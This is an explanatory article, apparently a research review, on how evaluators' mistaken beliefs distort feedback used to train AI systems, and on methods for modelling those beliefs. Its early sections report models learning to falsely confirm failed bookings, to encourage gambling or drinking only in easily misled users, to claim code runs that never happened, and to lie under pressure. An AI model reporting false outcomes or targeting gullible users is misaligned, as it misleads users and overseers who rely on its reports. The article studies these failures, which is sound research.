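The experiment is good evidence that this kind of feedback can teach false reports, but it exaggerates the incentive. Real booking tools don't fail every time. If honest failure reports score −1 and false confirmations score +1, lying gains 2 points per request when the tool always fails. With a tool that works 95% of the time, an assistant that tries to book and lies only after failures gains 0.1 points per request on average. Training could still teach it to lie, but would probably need more feedback.

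Real users might also be harder to fool than a language model playing a user, or they might check their email before rating the conversation. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study with human participants, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can lead language models to mislead evaluators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and programming questions.

### When only some users are easily misled

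Every user in the booking task had the same limited view. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when users vary. Simulated users described problems such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot therapist, and some gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users rated it this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving the other users appropriate advice.

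In the main version of this test, the chatbot received a description of each user's character, which might imply that the user was gullible. But the researchers got similar results when the only clue to a user's group was an arbitrary one, their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red and not in those who liked blue. When the users' opening messages gave no clue, it relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily misled users and 20% of conversations with other users.

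A booking assistant might learn to target users in the same way. If it could tell which users check for a confirmation email, it might report failures honestly to them and lie to everyone else. The researchers didn't test this, but such targeting would make the problem hard to find, because a developer who knows how the tool works would probably look to the assistant like a user who checks. With paid labellers, the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only the false reports that work on labellers in general.

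### False reports from o3 and later models

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), the research lab Transluce found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it gave a user a large number and claimed to have checked with code that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

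Transluce suggested that training might have rewarded such claims. If human raters couldn't tell whether the model had used a tool, they may have given higher ratings to answers that claimed it had. This would be the same mechanism as in the booking task, but Transluce studied only the model's behaviour and didn't observe its training.

Some of the other possible explanations don't involve mistaken evaluators. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its reasoning, and the released model can run Python while it reasons. A model trained to use code might keep describing its use of code after someone switches the tool off. The system also discarded o3's reasoning between messages, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, o3 may have had no record of its method and made up a plausible one.

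Researchers could test Transluce's suggestion by training two copies of the same model, one with raters who see which tools it used and one with raters who don't. If only the second copy learned to claim tool use that hadn't happened, the raters' mistaken beliefs would be the likely cause. The booking experiment is closer to this test than the o3 study is, because it compares a model before and after training on known feedback, but it used a much smaller model and simulated users.

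People also complained that the released version of o3 made false statements. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". We can't tell from such complaints how often this happened, and an invented fact in an email isn't necessarily a false claim about what the model did.

Zhu and colleagues found in their 2026 tests of tool failures that much more capable models still make false reports under some prompts. The researchers could count these reports because they knew which tools had failed. Someone rating only the final answer might have scored many of the false reports as successes.

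OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that a model can take a shortcut and still produce an answer that looks correct. It describes an early method for training models to report when they do this.

### Whether this is just deception

An assistant that claims a booking it never made seems to be lying, so one objection could be that the solution is to make AI systems more honest, whatever evaluators believe. Models do sometimes say things that conflict with what they believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures this separately from accuracy, because a model can be honestly mistaken. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models would lie under pressure.

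But training can teach an AI to give false reports without any intention to deceive. In the booking task, the assistant produced varied responses, and some that hid the error got high ratings, so the algorithm made similar responses more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore define deception by its results. They call a policy deceptive compared with another if it causes larger errors in the evaluator's beliefs and does at least as well on some objective, such as the reward used in training.

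A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it intends to deceive, because that reasoning may not reflect what actually causes its answer. Williams and colleagues let a model trained on the therapy task reason privately before answering. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while showing a willingness to manipulate them, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive.

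The AI's intent could still affect how it behaves in other tasks. An assistant that has learned only to say "booked" after a particular error may be harmless elsewhere, but one that has learned to mislead whoever rates it could find new ways to do so. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their tasks often carried over to others, so developers shouldn't assume that false reporting is limited to the task where they found it.

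Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and undervalue real work, which more honest AI systems would not solve. Suppose an assistant reads all forty pages of a tenant's lease and writes an accurate half-page summary. The tenant assumes from its length that the assistant skimmed the lease, so she gives the summary a low rating. After enough ratings like hers, the assistant may learn to add page references and minor clauses that she doesn't need. Every reference could be correct, so a rule against lying would not prevent this padding. A log showing that the assistant had read the whole lease might have changed her rating.

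## Mistaken beliefs about how the AI learns from feedback

An evaluator can know what an AI did and still misunderstand how it will learn from a score. Suppose someone is teaching a simulated kitchen robot to bake. The robot turns to face a table with a bowl and a tray on it, and the teacher gives it +1 to encourage it to pick up the bowl. A human helper would probably understand, but a standard learning algorithm credits the step the robot has just taken, so the robot becomes more likely to turn towards the table. It learns nothing about the bowl, because the reward came before it chose between the bowl and the tray and did not depend on that choice.

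### Rewards for the next step

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot through a reward signal, and found that people used the signal to encourage the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also report that people changed how they taught as they developed a mental model of the learner.

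Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot so that people could guide it as well as reward it. In a second user study, the modified robot did significantly better on several measures of learning. The guidance itself gave the robot useful information, and people may also have given clearer rewards once they had another way to offer hints. Later work provides some support for the second explanation, because people who had a separate button for encouragement used the reward signal less to encourage.

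People also tend to give more praise than criticism. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, found this in every condition of two experiments, as Thomaz and Breazeal had before them. Extra praise that every answer receives cancels out when the algorithm scores each answer on its own, but not when the algorithm adds up rewards over a whole run, because longer runs collect more of it. A robot that gets an extra 0.2 points for every step collects 0.8 extra points on a four-step route and 2 on a ten-step route.

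### The dog that never goes indoors

Suppose someone wants a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house, and gives it +1 point for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. If the dog is a *reward maximiser*, a learner that tries to collect as many points as possible over time, it can gain 0.5 points by stepping back and then forward again. If training ends for the day when the dog reaches the house, going in stops it from earning more points this way.

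We can check this for a dog standing one step from the house. Going in is worth 1 point. If γ is the discount factor, walking back and forth forever is worth

(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, this is about 2.1 points, so the dog stays outside. It goes in only if γ is below about 0.82. A larger reward at the door would also work, but it would have to exceed 2.1 points if γ is 0.9 and about 25 points if γ is 0.99. It is easier to take off a full point for each step back, so that a round trip gains nothing.

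Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people create such loops. In the first experiment, 39 people scored single steps by 24 different virtual dogs, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Of these people, 36 gave scores that created at least one loop with a positive total score. One six-step loop took the dog along the path and back through a garden it was supposed to avoid, and still earned 1.20 points on average.

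Thirty-five of the 39 people said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so their feedback probably didn't come from a belief that dogs won't accept punishment now for rewards later. They seem to have expected the dog to treat praise as information about which steps were right, rather than as a reward to collect. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found only one person whose scores suited a reward maximiser.

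Sixteen people rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which the researchers hadn't predicted. They may have meant to teach it to stay on the path first and to reach the house later, but a reward maximiser could earn points from them by pacing up and down the path.

Nobody in this experiment saw a dog exploit a loop, so Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 180 people in each, in which the learner responded to the scores. Some learners maximised reward. Others treated each score as evidence of what the person wanted and inferred which behaviour best explained all the scores so far.

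People taught the whole task to the learners that treated scores as evidence. The reward maximisers learned to keep to the path but often failed to go into the house. People did not respond by cutting the rewards for steps along the path any more than they did with the other learners. Reward maximisers that could plan ahead were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops.

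Simulated evaluators trained every type of learner, including reward maximisers, by giving a large reward for reaching the house along the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. People could have given the same feedback, but most of them did not.

People reduce their rewards as a dog improves. When the researchers programmed a dog to get better regardless of the feedback, the six-step loop was still worth 0.67 points after two days of perfect behaviour, but after seven perfect days the loop's average value was no longer clearly above zero. This reduction would not help much with a real reward maximiser, which might never behave perfectly for that long.

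The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog. The researchers told people that it would learn from their feedback but did not explain the algorithm, so the experiments show how people teach by default. People might have different expectations of robots and chatbots. They also seem to interpret punishment as communication when they think about its effects. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

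### Two learning rules designed for human scores

Researchers have also designed algorithms to suit the way people teach. One of them is TAMER, which Knox and colleagues used in their 2012 experiments. After the AI acts and the evaluator scores the action, TAMER updates a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score for action a in situation s. The AI then chooses the action with the highest predicted score:

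TAMER: choose the a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER ignores future scores. Its designers assumed that evaluators already consider an action's long-term effects when they score it, so adding up future scores would be a mistake.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced an alternative called COACH, which uses each score to adjust the policy directly instead of predicting scores. It does this through the policy-gradient formula, treating the score as an estimate of the action's advantage over what the AI would normally do.

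Both rules would get the dog into the house. TAMER predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it always chooses forward. Each time the evaluator scores a step, COACH makes the dog more likely to step forward and less likely to step back.

The two rules differ when an evaluator's score for the same action changes over time. Suppose a robot should stay still when it sees a ball. After a lot of praise, TAMER predicts a score of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The evaluator then gives only +1 for staying, because they think the robot has mostly learned the lesson. This score is lower than TAMER predicted, so TAMER might reduce its prediction for staying to 2.5, which is below the 3 for moving forward. The robot then moves forward, although the evaluator has just praised it for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this effect on a real robot. With COACH,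 any positive score makes staying more likely.

They also tested whether people change their scores as a learner changes. People recruited online watched a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog either crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. These are the average scores for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

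| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for starting the detour |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. This is good evidence against TAMER's assumption that an action has a fixed score, but it doesn't fit COACH perfectly either. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of 0, yet people gave the detour −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog's behavior with what they wanted as well as with what it usually did.

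COACH can tolerate some mistakes about the AI's current behaviour. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The dog has learned the best route, but the evaluator thinks it still usually crosses the green squares, and so gives the detour +6 and the best route +10. The correct advantages are −4 and 0, so both of the evaluator's scores are 10 points too high, and an error that is the same for every action cancels out on average. But training favours the detour if the evaluator stops praising the best route because it has become routine and still gives the detour +6 as an improvement on the old behaviour.

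MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. COACH is designed for trainers who do this, so we can't infer from the comparison which rule would work better for most people.

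The table matches each belief about the learner with the rule that suits it.

| What the evaluator thinks the AI does with a score | How the evaluator is likely to give feedback | Suitable learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collects points | Rewards the finished task and makes loops unprofitable | Reward maximisation |
| Remembers a grade for each action | Gives the same action the same score every time | TAMER |
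| Compares the action with its usual behaviour | Praises improvements, then praises them less | COACH |
| Takes a hint about what to do next | Gives a reward before the action | None of these |

TAMER and COACH can't use a hint about the next action because they assign each score to something the AI has already done. They match the score to what the AI was doing slightly before the person gave it, to allow for the fraction of a second people take to react.

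### Whether people teach differently when they know they are teaching

Knox and colleagues expected people to give different feedback if they knew that an AI was learning from it. In their first experiment, 57 students scored the moves of a TAMER agent playing the puzzle game Tetris. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from their scores and the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The groups gave feedback about equally often and trained agents that played about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of more than four. The groups could still have scored moves differently in ways that didn't affect TAMER.

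The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly. Some agents deliberately chose worse moves when the person gave feedback less often. Across everyone the researchers analysed, this had no significant effect on how often people gave feedback, and the agents learned to play worse. Among the 36 people left after the researchers removed unsuccessful trainers and those matched with them, these agents seemed to get more feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment provides clearer evidence that an AI's performance affects feedback, though it measured whether people gave praise or punishment rather than how often they responded.

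*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people playing the ultimatum game were more likely to seek a fair share when they thought they were training an AI, even when this cost them money. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The study included five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people in each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

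The students scoring Tetris had no money at stake, and both groups had the same task, judging moves. In the ultimatum game, each decision was both a choice about money and a lesson for the AI. Suppose someone would normally accept $2 out of $10 but rejects it to teach the AI to be fair. That rejection is misleading data if the developer wants to predict what people do in ordinary life, but it may be more useful than the person's normal choice if the developer wants the AI to make fair offers. The developer needs to know what the person thought the decision was for in both cases.

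### Corrections and thumbs in a chat

Chatbots make this harder because they can respond to feedback in two ways. Within a conversation, a language model can often work out what the user meant by a correction. If a developer later trains the model on a thumbs-down, the algorithm may receive only a low score for the whole answer. A user is therefore often mistaken if she expects training to reflect the same understanding of her feedback that the chatbot shows in conversation.

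A user makes this mistake when she likes a recipe but clicks thumbs-down to get rid of the joke at the end. Suppose half of all recipes come with a joke, whether the recipe is good or bad. If she ignored the jokes, good recipes would score +1 and bad ones −1. Because she gives every joke a thumbs-down, good recipes average 0 and bad ones still score −1. Training will remove the jokes, as she wanted, but it will also halve the score gap that teaches the model to write good recipes. If all the good recipes came with jokes and none of the bad ones did, both would score −1 and the model would learn nothing about recipe quality.

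Users also give corrections they mean only for themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify critical feedback from real conversations, and it labeled only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these labels. The user who wanted a vegan recipe probably assumes the chatbot will change only this recipe. An algorithm that treats her message as a general correction could teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone.

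Feedback that does apply to everyone can be very useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed it in 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's on these conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

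The judge was much more reliable when the researchers planted the errors themselves (kappa of 0.81). Gemini fixed 86.3% of these errors without feedback, 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong (roughly what a thumbs-down conveys), and 95.6% when told how to fix them. The models received the feedback as text and revised a single answer, so the study doesn't test what they would learn if developers trained them on it.

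Developers who use an AI judge to decide how useful user feedback is could underestimate it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations in which a model fixed the problem only when it had the feedback. When the judge compared the revisions made with and without feedback, it preferred the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It often favoured changes of style over corrections to the content.

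## Inferring the evaluator's beliefs and correcting for them

The vacuum owner's low rating misleads the learning algorithm only because the algorithm has no record of what the owner believes. A developer who knew that the owner thought hardwood was safe for the vacuum could read the rating as a wish for a clean living room, and still keep the vacuum out of that room. Belief modelling means estimating what the evaluator believes and using that estimate to interpret the feedback. This is difficult because the developer usually has to infer the belief from the same feedback that the belief distorts.

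### Estimating rewards and beliefs from ratings

Gong and Zhang designed a method for this called generalized reward learning (GeReL). It starts with clips of the robot, each with one rating. The developer also supplies a list of features that might matter to the evaluator, such as whether a room is clean. GeReL estimates how much weight the evaluator gives to each feature and what the evaluator expects each action to lead to in each situation.

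The method assumes that evaluators rate a clip by comparing it with what they expected the robot to do:

predicted rating = highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the robot, as the evaluator imagines it, would have taken the first action in the clip, p₂ is the same for the second action, and so on. These probabilities come from the evaluator's weights and believed dynamics, and better actions are more probable. Taking the nth root stops long clips from getting low ratings just because they contain more steps.

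The vacuum's owner believes that driving into the living room is worth 1 point and turning back is worth 0. By the logistic formula, the vacuum the owner imagines turns back only 27% of the time, so the owner rates a clip of the vacuum turning back 2.7 out of 10. An owner who knew the true odds would value driving in at −2.6 and rate the same clip 9.3.

But an owner who knows the odds could also give 2.7. If they valued a clean living room at 37 points, driving in would be worth 0.1 × 37 − 0.9 × 3 = 1 point to them as well. A second clip can separate the two explanations. Suppose the vacuum turns back from an equally important room full of loose cables, where everyone knows it gets stuck nine times in ten. The mistaken owner will give that clip 9.3, and the owner who badly wants clean rooms will give it 2.7.

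GeReL searches for the weights and beliefs that best explain all the ratings together. It starts by sampling from a broad range of possibilities. For each sample, it computes what an evaluator with those weights and beliefs would expect the robot to do, and predicts their ratings. It then shifts the range towards the samples that predicted the actual ratings well, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

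In the simulation with the swapped "up" and "down" commands, one corner of the grid was worth 5 points and another −5. Gong and Zhang also simulated an evaluator who was wrong about all four commands. The table shows the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones, where 0 would be perfect. SERD is an older method for estimating rewards and dynamics together, which Gong and Zhang adapted to ratings.

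| Method | Evaluator's beliefs | Error, two commands confused | Error, four commands confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Estimated | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Adapted SERD | Estimated | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL without belief estimation | Assumed correct | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Assumed correct | 23.3 | 28.0 |

Estimating beliefs removed only about half of the error. The test also favoured GeReL, because the simulated evaluators seem to have rated clips just as GeReL assumes, and real people might not.

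### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang therefore tried the method on people. Participants rated a robot that fetches coffee from a café. In the rain it can use an umbrella to stay dry, but holding both the umbrella and the cup may make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a mobile robot that didn't look human. The researchers recruited 20 people for each robot, removed those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, and kept 12 in each group.

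Before showing any clips, the researchers asked participants how likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella and how much they cared about the robot getting wet. On a five-point scale, people expected more spilling from the humanoid (3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047) and cared more about keeping it dry (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). The researchers had actually made the humanoid less likely to spill.

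Each person then rated seven clips. From the ratings alone, GeReL inferred that the humanoid's group expected more spilling and cared more about the robot getting wet, which matched their answers. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that the humanoid's group cared *less* about the robot getting wet. This may be because people who expect spills are reluctant to recommend the umbrella. An algorithm that assumes they know how rarely the humanoid spills would attribute that reluctance to indifference to rain.

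This is the most direct evidence that belief modelling can recover a preference from real feedback, but it is weak. With 12 people in each group and p-values this close to 0.05, either difference could be due to chance. The comparison also shows only which group scored higher on two questions. It doesn't establish that GeReL estimated any individual's beliefs accurately, and no robot learned from the results.

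### Starting with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied the same problem with demonstrations, in which a person controls the system instead of rating it. To separate the person's goals from their beliefs about how the system works, they started with tasks whose goals they already knew. If someone is trying to land a spacecraft between two flags and keeps crashing it, the mistakes are evidence of how they think the spacecraft moves. The researchers could then use their estimate of those beliefs to interpret the person's actions on tasks with unknown goals.

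In a test of part of this approach, 12 people played the video game Lunar Lander. They acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the method inferred that they had a slower version of the game in mind. A computer assistant then used each key press to infer where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever engine would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, so some of the improvement might have come from the lower speed.

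Even when a person's goal is known, their actions can fit many different beliefs. If there is only one task, a belief that every key leads straight to the target can explain everything the player does. Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by using several tasks with different targets and by assuming that the player's beliefs somewhat resembled the real dynamics. In simulation, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than their method.

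Developers could adapt this to feedback by asking evaluators to judge a practice task with a stated goal. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, for example, participants knew what each outcome was worth in dollars. If someone in such a game consistently preferred a costly route, the developer would have reason to suspect a mistaken belief about the van. An estimate of that belief would help with other tasks only if the person held the same belief there.

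### Separating what happened from what the evaluator expects next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to learn goals without working out exactly what the evaluator believes. They assume that people compare clips by their *bootstrapped return*, the reward inside the clip plus the value that the evaluator expects afterwards:

Σ r(s, a) + V(last situation)

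V depends on the evaluator's beliefs and can be wrong. The algorithm learns r and V from the same comparisons, then discards V and trains the robot on r with the true dynamics.

Their example is a robot that should reach some treasure quickly. Suppose it stands on the second of seven squares in a row, with the treasure on the seventh. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. In clip A it takes one step left, to the first square. In clip B it takes two steps right, to the fourth. The left end is a wall, but the evaluator thinks a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right, as in some video games.

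Evaluator who knows about the wall: A = −1 + 4 = 3, B = −2 + 7 = 5

Mistaken evaluator: A = −1 + 9 = 8, B = −2 + 7 = 5

The mistaken evaluator prefers A. An algorithm that assumes people judge by regret and know the true dynamics will infer that stepping left was a good move. Since the wall makes the left end a dead end, the algorithm can fit the preference only by assigning a large reward to the left end, and the robot then goes to the wall.

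With the bootstrapped return, the algorithm can attribute the preference to V instead. It learns what belongs in r from other comparisons, especially between clips that end on the same square, where V cancels out. Suppose that in one clip the robot waits on the first square and then moves to the second, and in another it waits on the third square and then moves to the second. The robot loses 2 points in both clips and ends in the same place, so the evaluator has no preference between them. The algorithm therefore learns no special reward for the left end, and the robot goes right.

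Marklund and Van Roy prove an *alignment theorem* about when this works. It rests on two axioms:

1. Some reward function describes what the evaluator wants in the long run, in the sense that they prefer whichever future has the higher expected total reward.
2. The evaluator compares two clips by imagining how each would continue, and prefers the clip whose imagined future they would rather have. They use the same picture of the robot's policy and dynamics for every clip, but the picture can be wrong. They must also imagine that a clip's effects eventually wear off.

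If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the evaluator's preferences between clips. In any such pair, r alone ranks long-run futures correctly. The proof measures each reward against the average reward per step that the evaluator imagines. A mistaken belief can change that average, but the change is the same for every step, so it doesn't affect which future is better. All the belief's other effects go into V.

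The researchers tested the method on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them thought the grid wrapped around at its edges. The method recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. The researchers had deliberately excluded pairs of clips with the same ending. Learning was faster when they used only such pairs, particularly if the evaluators' expectations about the future strongly influenced their choices. A developer could therefore speed up learning by comparing clips that end in the same situation, without modelling anyone's beliefs.

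The method depends on people judging by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that it fails if people judge by regret and are mistaken about the dynamics. In the treasure example, the algorithm would then learn that pushing left against the wall is rewarding in itself, and the robot would stay there pushing. This is a serious limitation, because Knox and colleagues' experiment favoured regret over partial return, and in GeReL's formula people also compare actions with the best ones they can imagine. The theorem also helps little with a chatbot's single answer, since usually nothing follows the answer for V to describe.

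### Features that the evaluator thinks are there

The bootstrapped return deals with beliefs about what comes after a clip, but it assumes that the evaluator saw the clip itself correctly. The evaluators who watched the simulated hand wrongly thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) develop a theory for such cases in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Lang's earlier work with Foote represented a belief as a probability for every possible run. The new theory assumes, more realistically, that people think in terms of a limited number of *features*, such as "the ball is held".

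Every run has true features, and the evaluator attributes certain features to it after seeing a video or a log. Each feature is worth some number of points to the evaluator, which the developer doesn't know. Then

true return = sum of (true amount of each feature × its worth)

feedback = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its worth)

Suppose the evaluators of the robot hand care about two features. Holding the ball is worth 1 point and scratching it is worth −0.5. In the first clip, the hand is in front of the ball and isn't holding it. The evaluators think there is a 90% chance that it is, see no scratch, and give a score of 0.9. A developer who knows what they believed can solve for the worth of a grasp:

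0.9 × grasp + 0 × scratch = 0.9, so grasp = 1

The developer has learned the value of a grasp from a clip that didn't contain one. The true return of this run is 0, so training will not reward the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball.

The clip leaves the worth of a scratch completely open, since −0.5, 0 and 5 all fit the feedback. Lang and Forré call what remains undecided the *ambiguity*. Formally, it consists of the differences between the true return function and every other return function that fits the same feedback. A second clip can remove it. If the evaluators clearly see the hand grasp the ball and scratch it, they give a score of 0.5:

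1 × grasp + 1 × scratch = 0.5, so scratch = −0.5

A model of the evaluator is *complete* when no ambiguity remains. This holds if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of features that evaluators believed they saw in some clip. Evaluators therefore have to notice some scratches, but not all of them. In one of Lang and Forré's own examples, a reviewer misses a security flaw in a piece of code. If the reviewer never notices any flaw, the feedback is consistent with a return function that rewards flaws. Once the reviewer has judged one piece of code whose flaw they did notice, the developer can infer the right values despite the missed flaw.

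All this assumes that the developer knows which features the evaluator uses, which is unlikely. Lang and Forré relax this assumption with *covering*. A developer might not have "the ball is held" as a feature but might have the position and pressure of each finger. If a weighted sum of these gives both how much the ball is held and how much the evaluator believes it is held, the finger model covers the evaluator's features, meaning it can represent everything they can. A covering model that is also complete gives the correct return function.

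A more detailed model has more unknowns, so it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own features do. Assumptions about what people care about can reduce this ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that must press a button on a small grid, which the evaluator sees from only one side. If the model allows mirror images of the same scene to have different rewards, the feedback can't determine those rewards. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that people don't care whether the scene is mirrored.

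For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a large AI model's internal activations. Research on language models has found that weighted sums of activations often correspond to human concepts. One copy of the model would read the full run, and a second would read only what the evaluator saw and ideally share the evaluator's blind spots. The developer would fit the feature values using the second copy's activations, then apply those values to the first copy's.

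Giving the second copy the right blind spots is hard. Lang and Forré suggest telling it to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, partly because an instruction might change what a model writes without changing its internal activations. If the evaluator only lacks information, the developer can more easily train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw, such as the final answer without the tool log, and show it the full log only when it scores new behaviour. Lang and Forré did not test any of these ideas in their paper.

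### When several explanations fit

The owner who thinks hardwood is safe can give the same rating as the owner who would give up 37 points for a clean room. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this problem. If we assume nothing about how people turn their goals into behaviour, no amount of data on their behaviour will reveal those goals.

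*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a short version of the proof. For any behaviour and any goal, we can suppose that the person makes decisions in a way that produces that behaviour whatever their goal is. This explanation fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour can't rule out the goal. One alarming rival explanation is that a person who seems good at getting what they want actually wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.

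Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies only when the process connecting goals and beliefs to feedback is unknown. GeReL's rating formula specifies that process and rules out an owner who gives high ratings to whatever they hate. But Gong and Zhang concede that different combinations of rewards and beliefs can still fit the same ratings. GeReL's choice between them depends partly on its starting assumptions about which weights and beliefs are likely.

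The reply seems right within limits, but it depends entirely on the formula. The cable room could distinguish the two owners only because the developer was sure that both knew about the cables. If a developer allows for any belief about any room, the second clip no longer distinguishes them, because an owner who badly wants clean rooms might also think the cables are almost impossible to cross. Some belief or goal has to be fixed by something other than the feedback, as the landing site was in Lunar Lander.

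Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, either by giving it some tasks with known goals or by assuming that the people were reasonably competent. Learning the biases sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less precisely than a conventional algorithm, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2019, so that loss might be much smaller now, but the algorithm would still have to assume something about people.

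### Correcting for a belief the evaluator doesn't have

A wrong model of the evaluator can do more harm than no model. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An AI system that wrongly assumes the student cares too much about immediate pleasures might infer that they enjoy writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

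Smaller errors can also matter. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluators of the robot hand were only 60% sure that it was holding the ball, when they were really 90% sure. The score of 0.9 then implies that a grasp is worth 1.5 points, and the second clip implies that a scratch is worth −1. Now let the robot choose between a firm grip, which always holds the ball and always scratches it, and a gentle grip, which holds it 40% of the time and never scratches it:

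True values: firm = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, gentle = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Inferred values: firm = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, gentle = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6

The robot learns the gentle grip, although the evaluators would be better off with the firm one. The mistake is entirely the developer's, because the evaluators saw the second clip correctly and were honest about both clips.

Belief modelling can also lead a developer to dismiss a real preference as the product of a mistaken belief. Some owners may know that the vacuum gets stuck on hardwood and not mind, because they are home all day and can free it. If the developer attributes every low rating for skipping the living room to ignorance, the vacuum will keep skipping it, however often these owners complain. A tenant who wants page references in a lease summary may need them for a dispute with her landlord. If the developer assumes she wants them only because she thinks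 the assistant skimmed the lease, a legitimate request will be discarded.

This gives developers a reason to keep the estimate uncertain. If the two explanations of a rating lead to different behaviour and the feedback doesn't show which is right, the developer can look for a clip that would distinguish them, or ask the evaluator.

### Asking evaluators what they were thinking

People's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable, so asking them what they believe may not reveal it. Wu (2026) tested such explanations in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method that psychologists call *choice blindness*. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with the response they had supposedly chosen and were asked why they chose it. On four of these pages, the response was the one they had rejected.

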